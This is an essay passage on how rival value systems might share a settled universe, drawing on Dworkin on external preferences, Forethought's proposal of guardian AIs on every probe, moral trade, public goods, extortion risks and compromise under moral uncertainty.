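Dworkin imagines that many people adore a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Suppose Sarah and Tom want the same flat equally badly. If officials also count the wishes of Sarah's fifty admirers, she will get the flat and keep winning such contests. Her preferences will in effect count for more than Tom's, even though nobody has officially given them extra weight. Dworkin says the same about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. The theory that everyone's preferences count equally implies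 that the Nazi is wrong, so its supporters can't consistently tell officials to try to give him what he wants.

A utilitarian might answer that she isn't endorsing the Nazi's theory, only counting his disappointment. Dworkin thinks this distinction fails, because officials would have a duty both to defeat the Nazi's theory of justice and to help fulfil it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the admirers' wishes fails to treat the admirers as equals. Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. A man who gives his only vote to Sarah has none left for himself, but an admirer can report a wish for Sarah's success and still have all his wishes for himself counted in full.

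Dworkin concludes that people have a right to moral independence. A government may not restrict someone's liberty because others find his way of life degrading, even if they are a large majority. It may still restrict him to prevent violence, since that reason doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of his character. Under this right, the traditionalists couldn't ban digital minds merely because they found the idea offensive.

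The drawback is that kindness can be an external preference too. Someone who wants a distant famine to end has a preference about what other people get, just as the Nazi does. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang discusses altruistic and antisocial preferences separately from political and moral ones. There is a good case for treating altruistic preferences differently from antisocial ones, since ignoring generosity, unlike ignoring spite, seems to protect nobody.

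### Speaking for the victims

If external preferences don't count, the suffering-preventers' wishes about the traditionalists' farms might seem not to count. But Dworkin's reply to another of Hart's objections suggests that they have a better argument than appealing to their own wishes.

Hart pointed out that the English liberals who campaigned to legalise homosexual relationships in the 1960s were mostly not asking for anything for themselves. Dworkin answers that they appealed to justice, not to how many people wanted reform, so their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had supported it. He objects only to treating the popularity of a moral opinion as a reason to act on it, not to people voting for foreign aid or for the good of later generations.

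We can apply the same test to the farms. If the animals are in pain, the case for stopping it is equally strong whether or not anyone has noticed. The animals' wish to avoid pain is a personal preference because it is about what happens to them, and Dworkin's rule gives no reason to ignore it. The suffering-preventers are then making a claim on behalf of the animals, who can't make it themselves.

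This changes the calculation with the parochial side's 1%. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 reflects how bad the practice is for its victims, and the other 950 reflects how much it upsets the cosmopolitan side. Dworkin's rule would remove the 950, raising the total to 0.94. But most cosmopolitans would deny that the figure includes their distress. They would say 1,000 is their estimate of how much the suffering matters, and ignoring external preferences doesn't show whether that estimate is right.

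Believers can also claim to speak for victims. A missionary may think that heretics are ruining their own souls, and a clan may think that neglect wrongs its ancestors. The suffering-preventers would answer that we can observe an animal's pain but not a danger to a soul. This answer works well for hens but less well for digital minds, because nobody knows how to observe whether a computer is in pain. The expansionists also have trouble identifying a victim, since an empty galaxy contains nobody to speak for.

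### A guardian in every settlement

If victims have claims of their own, one remedy is a floor, meaning a short list of prohibitions that apply everywhere. Most people would put torture and slavery on it. Even torture is hard to define, since people willingly go through painful initiations and are proud of them afterwards. Any list would also be hard to enforce across billions of galaxies.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes a way to do it. Every craft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the settlement the craft founded. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does nothing but enforce contracts, protect property and defend its people.

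The guardian has to be nearby because galaxies are so far apart. If someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the burden of responding to somebody else. If defenders have the advantage in space, as William MacAskill suspects, cruel settlements are safe from invasion as well as peaceful ones. With enough settlements, rare disasters become likely. If each of 20 billion galaxies had one chance in a billion of becoming a place of vast suffering, we should expect about 20 of them to do so.

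Each guardian would forbid:

- seizing resources that belong to others, or wasting resources in a race to claim new ones
- doing anything that could destroy the universe
- creating suffering on an astronomical scale
- launching probes without a copy of the guardian, or building an AI that could interfere with it.

The danger to the universe might come from false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately.

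The inhabitants would decide everything else, and could live under a king, an abbot or no government. The guardian might also enforce contracts between settlements for people who wanted that, which would help the whale hunters and hen keepers trust each other's promises. It might collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone.

In the 1% example, the parochial side spends a thousandth of everything, or 20 million galaxies, on its practice. The guardians would certainly stop that, but they would probably not stop the traditionalists' farms, because Forethought is concerned with suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and one planet's farms could not cause nearly that much. The suffering-preventers would therefore get their way where most of the suffering might be, but not on Earth.

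### What the guardians would cost

The greatest drawback is that mistakes in the code could be permanent. A code that forbids too much and is hard to change could block moral progress, but dangerous groups will find a way around one that forbids too little or is too easy to change. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an EA Forum post about settling space, observes that almost every past society made serious moral errors, such as owning slaves and beating children. A code written in 1750 to protect property might have protected slave owners.

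Forethought would let the guardians accept new prohibitions if everyone voted for them, but leaves open who gets to vote, which matters a great deal to small groups. If a majority is enough, an expansionist population that had grown a billionfold could ban farming, and a large enough faith could ban blasphemy. Dworkin's rule would be a useful safeguard because supporters of a new prohibition would have to show that the practice harms somebody. The expansion of space will also eventually put distant settlements out of reach of any message, so updates would stop working there.

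The guardians' design could also be flawed, and if they were all identical, one bug could affect every settlement at once. Forethought suggests using several designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, a single design would give a 1% chance that every guardian fails. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, though it would probably control only about a hundredth of the settlements. Variety is better for limiting suffering, because most settlements would still be safe, but much worse for preventing vacuum decay, because a single failure could destroy everyone. Forethought wants the expected number of failures over the whole future to be well below one. With about 10²² stars in reach, each star's guardian would need less than one chance in 10²² of ever failing.

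Forethought thinks the guardians might also need to monitor every large industrial facility and check how people use their computers. It hopes they could leave individuals alone. That seems realistic for superweapons and spacecraft, which presumably take a lot of industry to build. Suffering could be harder to detect, because a computer full of tortured minds may look just like one full of happy minds from outside. A guardian would have to examine what was running on it. Engineers might design an inspection that reveals only whether anyone is suffering, but they would need to know how to recognise suffering in a computer. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code.

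Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, and most lives might come after that point, free of surveillance. But Forethought acknowledges that this would not prevent suffering afterwards. Those who want to prevent suffering would therefore want the guardians to stay on forever.

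The expansionists would lose the least. They might have to wait while people agreed on the code, but even a long delay would put very little of the universe out of their reach. People who value privacy or self-rule would lose something even if they never broke a rule. The traditionalists could keep their farms, but they would have to accept that a machine they didn't choose might one day receive orders to close those farms.

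A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the proposal would rather test such arrangements inside the solar system first. People could receive ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then receive ten times more. The commenter estimates that it would take about seven further steps for each person to have a full share of the Sun's output. This would reveal some mistakes while people could still correct them, although it couldn't show what happens when neighbours are a million light years apart.

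### Leaving, and being born inside

A floor that stops only astronomical suffering still allows much ordinary cruelty. A settlement of 10,000 people could beat its children or marry off its daughters by force without a guardian intervening. Forethought's sketch has no rule about children or the right to leave.

A right to leave would make many harsh ways of life easier to accept. If a monk fasts and sleeps on stone in a monastery he can leave, outsiders have little reason to interfere. But the right does little for him unless he knows what life is like elsewhere, can get there and has somewhere that will take him in. These conditions are harder to meet in space. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, and someone who left for another galaxy would never speak to her family again. The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia*, which keep out news of other places, would make leaving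 harder still.

The founders of a settlement may have agreed to its rules, but their consent doesn't cover the children born there. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the courts had heard from only one of the three children involved. A child who leaves school at 14 can still move to a city at 20, but she will find it harder to earn a living there.

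The guardian could protect such children by meeting each of them privately at adulthood, describing the alternatives and offering free passage. The traditionalists might reasonably see that as recruitment by a rival. It could also threaten their community's survival. If a tenth of each generation left and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, about 35% of the community would remain after ten generations, and fewer than 3 people in 100,000 after a hundred. The Amish also lose some of their young people, but they have grown because they have large families. So a community can survive when its children are free to leave, but it has to persuade enough of them to stay.

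A right to leave doesn't help beings that can't use it. A hen can't ask to leave, and the owner of a digital mind could switch it off before it asked. Only minimum standards that apply everywhere can protect them, which is a reason to set those standards higher for them than for adults who can leave.

### Customs and ways of life

How much the traditionalists would lose under a higher floor depends on which practices it rules out. If they slaughter animals painfully only because their grandparents had no better method, they might lose 2% of what they care about by changing the method, and the suffering-preventers would have one less reason to object. If the painful death is part of a ritual central to their religion, they might lose 80% under a ban.

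Outsiders often can't tell whether believers could accept a change to a practice. Many Muslim authorities accept stunning an animal before slaughter as long as it could have recovered, while most Orthodox Jewish authorities don't allow any stunning before the cut. A rule requiring such stunning is therefore a small adjustment for some believers but makes meat unavailable to others. Technology might help if traditionalists would accept animals that feel no pain, but some might think a sacrifice has no meaning unless the animal loses something.

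A test from Dworkin could help here. Many people dislike pornographic posters partly because they want a certain kind of neighbourhood and partly because they despise the customers, and nobody can separate the two motives. When motives are mixed in this way, Dworkin would allow a restriction if it does no serious damage to the people restricted, even by their own judgment. A zoning law passes the test if buyers of pornography have to travel no further than buyers of stereos or diamonds. By the same test, the suffering-preventers could insist on a change of knives or a different breed of animal without first proving that their motives were pure.

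People can exaggerate what is essential "in their own eyes." If only essential practices are exempt, every group will say that all its practices are essential. A group's history provides some evidence of whether this is true. If a group kept a custom through persecution, it is probably sincere in calling the custom essential, while a group that has changed a custom twice for convenience can probably change it again. Offering payment would be another test, since people tend to accept money for giving up something they don't much need.

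Some groups will be telling the truth, and in those cases there may be no arrangement that gives both sides nearly what they want. If the ritual continues, the suffering-preventers who think nothing can make up for extreme suffering can't accept the result. If it stops, the traditionalists lose most of what they wanted Earth for. That loss doesn't mean the practice should be allowed to continue. Slavery was essential to the way of life of plantation owners in the American South, and they lost that way of life when slavery ended, but the people they had enslaved were still entitled to be free.

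## Trade, shared goods and threats between value systems

The suffering-preventers could stop painful slaughter on the traditionalists' farms without a ban, by paying the traditionalists to change their methods or promising something in return, such as leaving the nearest stars empty. Such a deal would be a moral trade, meaning an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards. The two groups could make it without agreeing about whether animals matter.

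### Victoria and Paul

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) introduces the idea with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on modern farms. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty in poor countries. He eats meat because it is a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria cares about poverty too, but much less than she cares about animals, and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time.

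Paul thinks several hundred extra dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, because two people now avoid meat instead of one. The deal works because each makes a small sacrifice that matters a lot to the other.

Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could still redirect $1,000 and spend the other $9,000 on his campaign.

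The deal can also work if the donors disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective per dollar as the other's, each will think the two $1,000 donations together help their own side only as much as a single $500 donation to their campaign would. The deal instead sends $2,000 to Oxfam, so both should accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

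Ord's own definition is broader, since it covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible. It includes cases in which Victoria pays a stranger who only wants the money to stop eating meat. It also includes trades between people whose values differ only in whom they favour, such as two women who each put their own family first. People with parochial values can therefore trade with one another as well as with cosmopolitans.

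### Trust and baselines

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, and he distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal. Victoria, for example, can't watch everything Paul eats. Friends can ask each other, while strangers could check receipts or put down deposits that they would lose if they cheated.

Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, someone should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and breaking it wouldn't damage their reputation. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong makes a safer partner. The expansionists might therefore have more reason to trust a traditionalist's promise than the traditionalists have to trust a promise from an expansionist who weighs consequences.

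Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to give up meat for his health, Victoria gains nothing from their deal, and Paul may not know what he would have done without it. Ordinary shopping rarely has this problem, since a greengrocer wouldn't have given the vegetables away. Contract law can't help, and the problem gets worse over time, because nobody can know what Paul would otherwise be eating in 20 years. Ord thinks it is smallest in deals that last about a year, between friends or people of known character. An agreement about galaxies would last far longer, and the parties might be strangers.

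A market in moral trades could also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, the traditionalists could announce plans for a hundred farming planets they don't want. Ord replies that people would stop offering to pay if they thought their offers did more harm than good. That would limit the damage, but it would also prevent honest trades.

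Attempts to organise moral trade have had mixed results. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. Gore gained votes where they could change the result, and Nader kept votes towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. In 2012 the site Repledge planned to pair equal donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades.

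### Compromise instead of a contest

Groups that don't trade may end up fighting for control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AGI. The winner will impose its values everywhere. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists would remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value for each is 50.

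They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals. The welfarists would start with the animals the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and would keep some members of every species. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as winning, so each side would get 60 for certain. Both can get more than half of what they want because the ecologists care more about diversity and majestic animals than about the number of termites.

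The deal can still fail if both sides are overconfident about winning. Its terms also depend on power, so if the ecologists really had a 90% chance of winning, they would have no reason to accept 60. Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way around it.

Some agents would favour the gamble even at equal odds. Suppose an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would have only a quarter of the value of one made from all of it, while a 50% chance of getting all the matter has an expected value of half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

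Tomasik notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to give up one sacred value for another. The traditionalists might refuse to give up a ritual for a thousand galaxies but agree to give it up to save a shrine. Refusing the galaxies therefore wouldn't prove that they would never give up the ritual.

Distance makes bargaining slow. Delegates from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around the Milky Way, would need 110 million years to travel to a congress at its centre and send back the result, even at the speed of light. Tomasik suggests settling the terms before the first probes leave. Each galaxy could also have a mix of factions, so that its ecologists and welfarists could watch each other. But he doubts that anyone's goals would stay the same for billions of years.

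Tomasik wants to reduce suffering and has serious doubts about settling space. But he is willing to let others do it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes they will adopt safeguards against suffering in return. The suffering-preventers could offer the expansionists roughly this deal.

### Whether people would accept

Most Americans say they would accept a moral trade, at least when it involves redirecting an imaginary donation. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, reports two survey experiments from 2024 with 4,383 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. A friend suggested that both give the money to a charity instead. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86% accepted, compared with 73% when they were pro-choice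 and pro-life.

Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran the second experiment in the last days of the presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with public parks. About 83% still accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% versus 88%). The strength of the opponent's partisanship made almost no difference, although in theory a strong partisan gives up more by agreeing.

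In the first study, Pelc also asked what might make people hesitate. The most common worry was that Taylor would cheat, which 27% chose in the party version and 23% in the abortion version. The share who said a deal would betray their beliefs was 4% for parties and 12% for abortion. Telling people how members of Congress trade votes made them less willing to accept a deal, although Pelc had expected it to make such deals seem normal.

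Participants had no real money at stake, and most people like children's hospitals more than political advertisements. The deal also left both causes about where they would have been without it, and nobody had to change how they lived, whereas Paul had to give up meat. The surveys therefore suggest that few people object to moral trade in principle, but they don't suggest that people would give up a ritual as part of a trade.

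Pelc's draft found no statistically significant evidence that completing a trade made people warmer towards the other side, but Pelc's later abstract for *Moral Trade Under Polarization* suggests that trading may increase political tolerance.

Larger trades already happen. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon. Pelc counts this as a moral trade and notes that more than 140 similar swaps have followed.

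### Hybrid goods

A trade is harder to arrange when both sides have linear values and want the same galaxies. One solution is a hybrid good, a single use of resources that is good by the standards of two or more value systems. For example, some people want the future to contain as much bliss as possible and others want as much wisdom as possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that they could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

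If two such groups each own half the galaxies and don't cooperate, each gets half of its ideal. A perfect hybrid would give each its full ideal, doubling what it has. With *n* equal groups, each would get 1/*n* on its own, so a hybrid could make them at most *n* times better off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) finds the gains fairly limited, because a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once.

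It is hard to imagine a hybrid that would suit many groups. A society that is both blissful and wise might work for two, but a third might want its members to speak only Welsh, a fourth might want them to live in silence, and a fifth might want the galaxy to contain nobody. With 100 groups, each would gain from a hybrid that achieved more than 1% of its ideal, but if each ideal is very specific, a mixture might not achieve even that.

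### Pooling for a shared good

People can gain far more if they already share a value. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it either with copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values both linearly, but values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations.

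If they all act alone, they all make copies of themselves. Forethought points out that each of them would be much better off if they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead. Let *N* be the number of people and *r* the number of times more each person values the private good. If one galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, then:

Value to each person from acting alone = *r* = 1,000

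Value to each person from pooling = *N* = 1,000,000

Pooling makes each person *N*/*r* times better off, so everyone gains when *N* is greater than *r*. In this case, *N*/*r* is a thousand.

| Contributors | Value to each from pooling | Compared with acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | a tenth as good |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | equally good |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as good |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as good |

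The private good could also be parochial, such as a galaxy reserved for one's own descendants. A million people devoted almost entirely to their own families might therefore vote to spend everything on strangers. If so, the strength of people's cosmopolitan values matters less than how many people share them and what exactly they share.

Forethought also considers people whose wants for ordinary goods, such as food and housing, can be fully met. In its example, total wealth is $100 trillion and people value copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

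| Who controls the wealth | Ordinary goods | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler | $400 | almost everything | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

With fewer than 5 billion people, even perfect cooperation would produce none of the shared good. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. On this model, spreading power widely helps produce the shared good only if people can act together.

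### Free-riding

The happy civilisations are a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but that each would rather have others pay for. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* quotes the economist Milton Friedman's 1962 description of the problem. Friedman wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief just as much when someone else paid for it.

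In the post *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano gives the example of a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares only a millionth as much about each peasant as about himself. Giving a dollar away is therefore worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he gives nothing. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000 and he loses only $1. The tax is worth ten times its cost to him, so he votes for it.

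The million galaxy owners have the same problem. When everyone contributes, each gets a value of 1,000,000. An owner who secretly kept her galaxy would lose 1 unit of the shared good and gain 1,000 from her copies, for a total of 1,000,999. Everyone else has the same reason to cheat, and if they all do, each ends up with 1,000.

They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody could benefit from the scheme without contributing, but one stubborn or confused person would block it for the other 999,999. A contract that needed only 90% of them would survive a few refusals, but each person might refuse in the hope that enough others would sign.

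Forethought calculated how often such a 90% contract would succeed if everyone had to decide without knowing what others would do. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as the private one, the contract would succeed about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1% as much, it would succeed 99% of the time. If those 100 million people valued the shared good only 0.001% as much, the contract would almost never succeed, even though each person would gain $900 in value for every $1 they paid.

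Better technology could help people make binding promises, but it might also create new ways to cheat. Someone who expected to be asked to contribute to a shared good could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about it. The organisers would then have no reason to include her, and the others would fund what she used to want. If everybody did this, nobody would be left to fund it. Forethought doubts that a reliable voluntary solution exists but hasn't ruled one out, particularly one in which people can see who contributed in earlier rounds.

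### The case for taxation

Governments solve the free-rider problem by making everyone pay. Forethought thinks shared goods would be best provided if many people had power and one or a few governments could tax them for the goods they voted for. Millions of fully independent settlements would provide shared goods badly because nobody could make them contribute, which is a drawback of letting each group rule its own part of space.

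Taxation makes some people worse off. If 900,000 galaxy owners value happy civilisations and the other 100,000 don't, a tax on everyone would take 100,000 galaxies from people who get nothing they want in return. Exempting them would be fairer, but anyone could avoid the tax by pretending not to care. Christiano would be happy to exempt purely selfish people, but points out that a government can't just ask people whether they want to pay.

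The traditionalists would have less to fear from such a tax if it applied only to distant galaxies, because a tax on Earth or the Sun would take what they care about most. They might still object to the principle, since a majority that can tax them to fund happy civilisations could also tax them for other purposes.

### When pooling fails

Pooling only helps people who have both private and shared goals, since people who agree about everything don't need a deal and people who share no goals have nothing to pool for. Even people who share a goal may not give more when pooling makes their contributions achieve more. People today rarely give much more to charity when they learn that it does far more good than they thought. Forethought suggests that many of them spend a roughly fixed share of their income on others. If they always gave 2%, pooling wouldn't make them give more.

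Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods when private wants are limited. Suppose there are 1,000 units of wealth, and no one wants more than 1 unit for themselves. A single ruler would keep 1 and spend 999 on the shared good. Now suppose 100 people share power, and each values a unit spent on the shared good only a thousandth as much as the unit they keep. Even if they all gave up their own units together, each would lose more than they gained, so they would keep 100 in total and spend 900.

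Pooling may even favour parochial values. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a benefit to her nation 100 times as much as the same amount of a good shared by all 10 billion people. If her nation has 1 billion people who feel the same way, she does better by pooling with them than with everyone. They are only a tenth of the world's population, but she values what they would fund 100 times as much. If her nation had only 50 million people, she would do better by cooperating with everyone. Members of large nations and faiths may therefore be less interested in cosmopolitan projects than equally loyal members of small ones.

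A shared good could also be worthless or harmful. People might use their galaxies to punish wrongdoers far too severely, or leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which would dismay expansionists.

### Cooperation with distant agents

A person might have reason to contribute to a shared good even if nobody else on Earth did. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts from the possibility that the universe, or a collection of universes, contains vast numbers of agents who reason much as we do but are too far away for us to affect. Someone who chooses the shared good gets evidence that many of them do too. She benefits from what they create if she values it wherever it exists, but she would gain nothing if they made copies of themselves instead. Forethought argues that this would remove the temptation to free-ride, because keeping her own galaxy for herself would be evidence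 that the others had kept theirs. Even a dictator, who has nobody on Earth to pool resources with, could find this persuasive. But the argument works only for people who think evidence about distant choices is a reason to act, and many philosophers think that only the effects of our actions matter. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the gains would be.

### Why threats fall hardest on those who care about suffering

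A group that can trade with another group may also be able to threaten it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to do it. Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and might lose everything if he refuses. Either way, he would be better off if Alice had never been there, which wouldn't be true if she had offered him an honest trade.

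People who care about others' suffering are especially vulnerable to threats. To threaten a selfish man, someone has to be able to reach him or his property. But if people care about every being that can suffer, a landowner could threaten them by saying he will mistreat animals on his own land. Defending a border wouldn't protect them, and threatening the same thing in return wouldn't work if he doesn't care about animals. They would probably be unwilling to do so anyway, since carrying out the threat would cause the suffering they want to prevent.

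Threats can cause large losses even if nobody carries them out. Forethought warns that people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion. Giving in may also encourage more demands.

Carrying out threats can cancel most of the value of a bargain. Suppose a deal would give the suffering-preventers 90% of their ideal if nobody made threats, and that carrying out a threat would use 1% of all resources. If they think resources used to cause suffering do 1,000 times as much harm as the same resources could do good, the harm would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times the value of their ideal. A 5% chance of this lowers the expected value of the deal from 0.9 to 0.4, and a 9% chance lowers it to zero. For someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, a 5% chance lowers it by only 0.0005.

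These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two groups doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Because of that difference, the expansionists and the suffering-preventers could reasonably disagree about whether the same agreement, with the same risk of threats, was better than an empty universe.

A limit on how good the future can be doesn't necessarily help. Some people think goods and bads each have a maximum value and should be counted separately. If the future is large enough to reach both limits, and the limits are equally large, the good and the bad cancel out. Forethought concludes that such a future would have a value of at most zero, even if only a small part of its resources went to carrying out threats.

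Pooling could make the problem of threats worse, because one threat can put pressure on every member of a large group that shares a strong dislike of something. Forethought doesn't expect this to outweigh the gains for most people, but those focused on preventing suffering might lose overall because they face more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

Societies already discourage extortion by making it a crime. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes this as a way to make threats less profitable and also suggests forming coalitions to punish anyone who makes them. The guardians in every settlement, if they worked, could do the same in space. Forethought isn't sure that all groups would agree to such a system or that it would last, since some may expect to gain from threats.

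In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes that agents adopt an extra, otherwise meaningless goal so that threats target it instead of what they already value. If somebody carried out such a threat, little of real value would be lost. An AI system might be able to adopt such a goal. People would find it hard to start caring deeply about something meaningless, and the threatener would have to believe that they did.

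The suffering-preventers might therefore benefit from using part of their share to prevent threats. In the example above, a 5% risk reduced the value of a deal from 0.9 to 0.4. Giving up a third of that 0.9 in exchange for a ban that everyone obeyed would leave them with 0.6.

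## What shares would be fair, and why compromise at all

The suffering-preventers are sure that painful slaughter is a grave wrong, so they need a reason to settle for less of it instead of none. They may have to compromise because the traditionalists could fight back or stop cooperating on other things. These pragmatic reasons disappear once one side can win without losses. A principled reason would apply even to the stronger side, and the most likely candidates are respect for people who disagree and doubt about one's own values.

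### Simon May's challenge

The philosopher Simon May argues that political disagreement never gives us a principled reason to compromise. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, tests this claim on a simple case. Adele prefers policy X, Betty prefers policy Z, and policy Y lies between them. They know each other's arguments thoroughly, and neither has changed her mind. A procedure that both consider legitimate has favoured X, and Betty will obey it, so Adele risks nothing by insisting on X. If she thinks X is the best policy, all things considered, she can't coherently believe that she has most reason to choose Y.

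Kappel accepts that last step but thinks disagreement can affect which policy is best. If X would benefit one half of the population and Z the other half, Y might be attractive because it treats both halves evenly. Adele might also value compromising as a way to show respect or civic friendship. These considerations could make Y the best policy.

They matter more if the disagreement also makes Adele less confident. Suppose she thinks X is 10 points better than Y if her values are right and 10 points worse if Betty's are, and she counts respect for Betty as 3 points in favor of Y. At 95% confidence in her own values, X is ahead by 9 points on average, so respect for Betty can't change the decision. If learning that an equally thoughtful person disagrees lowers her confidence to 60%, X is ahead by only 2 points and she should choose Y. She still thinks X is probably the better policy, and she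 would choose it if she didn't count respect for Betty. This is an answer to May's supporters, who could say that she has changed her mind and not conceded anything.

Respect for an opponent is a weak reason to compromise when the compromise harms somebody else. An abolitionist with enough votes to end slavery had no duty to leave some people enslaved just because slaveholders sincerely disagreed. If the suffering-preventers are right about how much animals matter, they have little reason to accept painful slaughter out of respect for the traditionalists. But the expansionists could leave Earth alone out of respect without harming anyone who exists.

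A reason to compromise also doesn't determine which compromise to choose. Kappel points out that countless tax systems lie between one that taxes the rich heavily and one that taxes them at a lower rate than everyone else, and some are almost identical to one of these extremes. Choosing the midpoint would reward exaggeration, since the traditionalists could shift it in their favor by demanding the whole Milky Way.

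### One person with divided values

Rosa is 60% confident in cosmopolitan values and 40% confident in parochial ones. She has $100,000 to divide between a global charity and her home town. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* compares several methods for a similar donor torn between global health and future generations.

Rosa could follow whichever theory she believes most and give everything to the global charity. But the result depends on how she counts theories. If her 60% is split among three cosmopolitan theories at 20% each, the parochial theory becomes her favourite and the town gets everything. This method also ignores how much is at stake. In one of Lloyd's examples, one option scores 10 by the theory the chooser slightly favours and −10 by the other, while a second scores 9 by both. Following the favoured theory means taking the first, although the second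 is nearly ideal by either theory.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids that mistake. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option, and Rosa would average it across the theories, weighted by her confidence in each. Lloyd supposes that each theory values a dollar for its preferred cause five times as much as a dollar for the other. If Rosa gives *c*% of her money to the global charity, the average is

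0.6(100 + 4*c*) + 0.4(500 − 4*c*) = 260 + 0.8*c*

This keeps rising until the charity has everything. If the parochial reasons were all twice as strong, the average would be 460 − 0.8*c*, and the town would get everything. Rosa therefore needs a common scale for theories that may not have one, and a change of scale can reverse her decision.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider a method in which Rosa imagines the theories as negotiators and gives more influence to the one she believes more. Because the talks are imaginary, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed, so she has to decide. One possibility is a lottery that gives the cosmopolitan negotiator a 60% chance of controlling all the money. If both theories are neutral about risk, the negotiated outcome is then a 60–40 split.

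But if the cosmopolitan theory values donations by the square root of their size, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. Its negotiator would then settle for less, so the bargain would give the global charity only about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's caution about risk should affect its share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt themselves tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness.

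Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea of a moral parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to Rosa's confidence in it. Under simple majority rule, 60 cosmopolitan delegates out of 100 could win every vote. If a randomly drawn ballot decided each vote instead, the parochial delegates would have a 40% chance of winning, and the cosmopolitan delegates would have a reason to make a deal with them.

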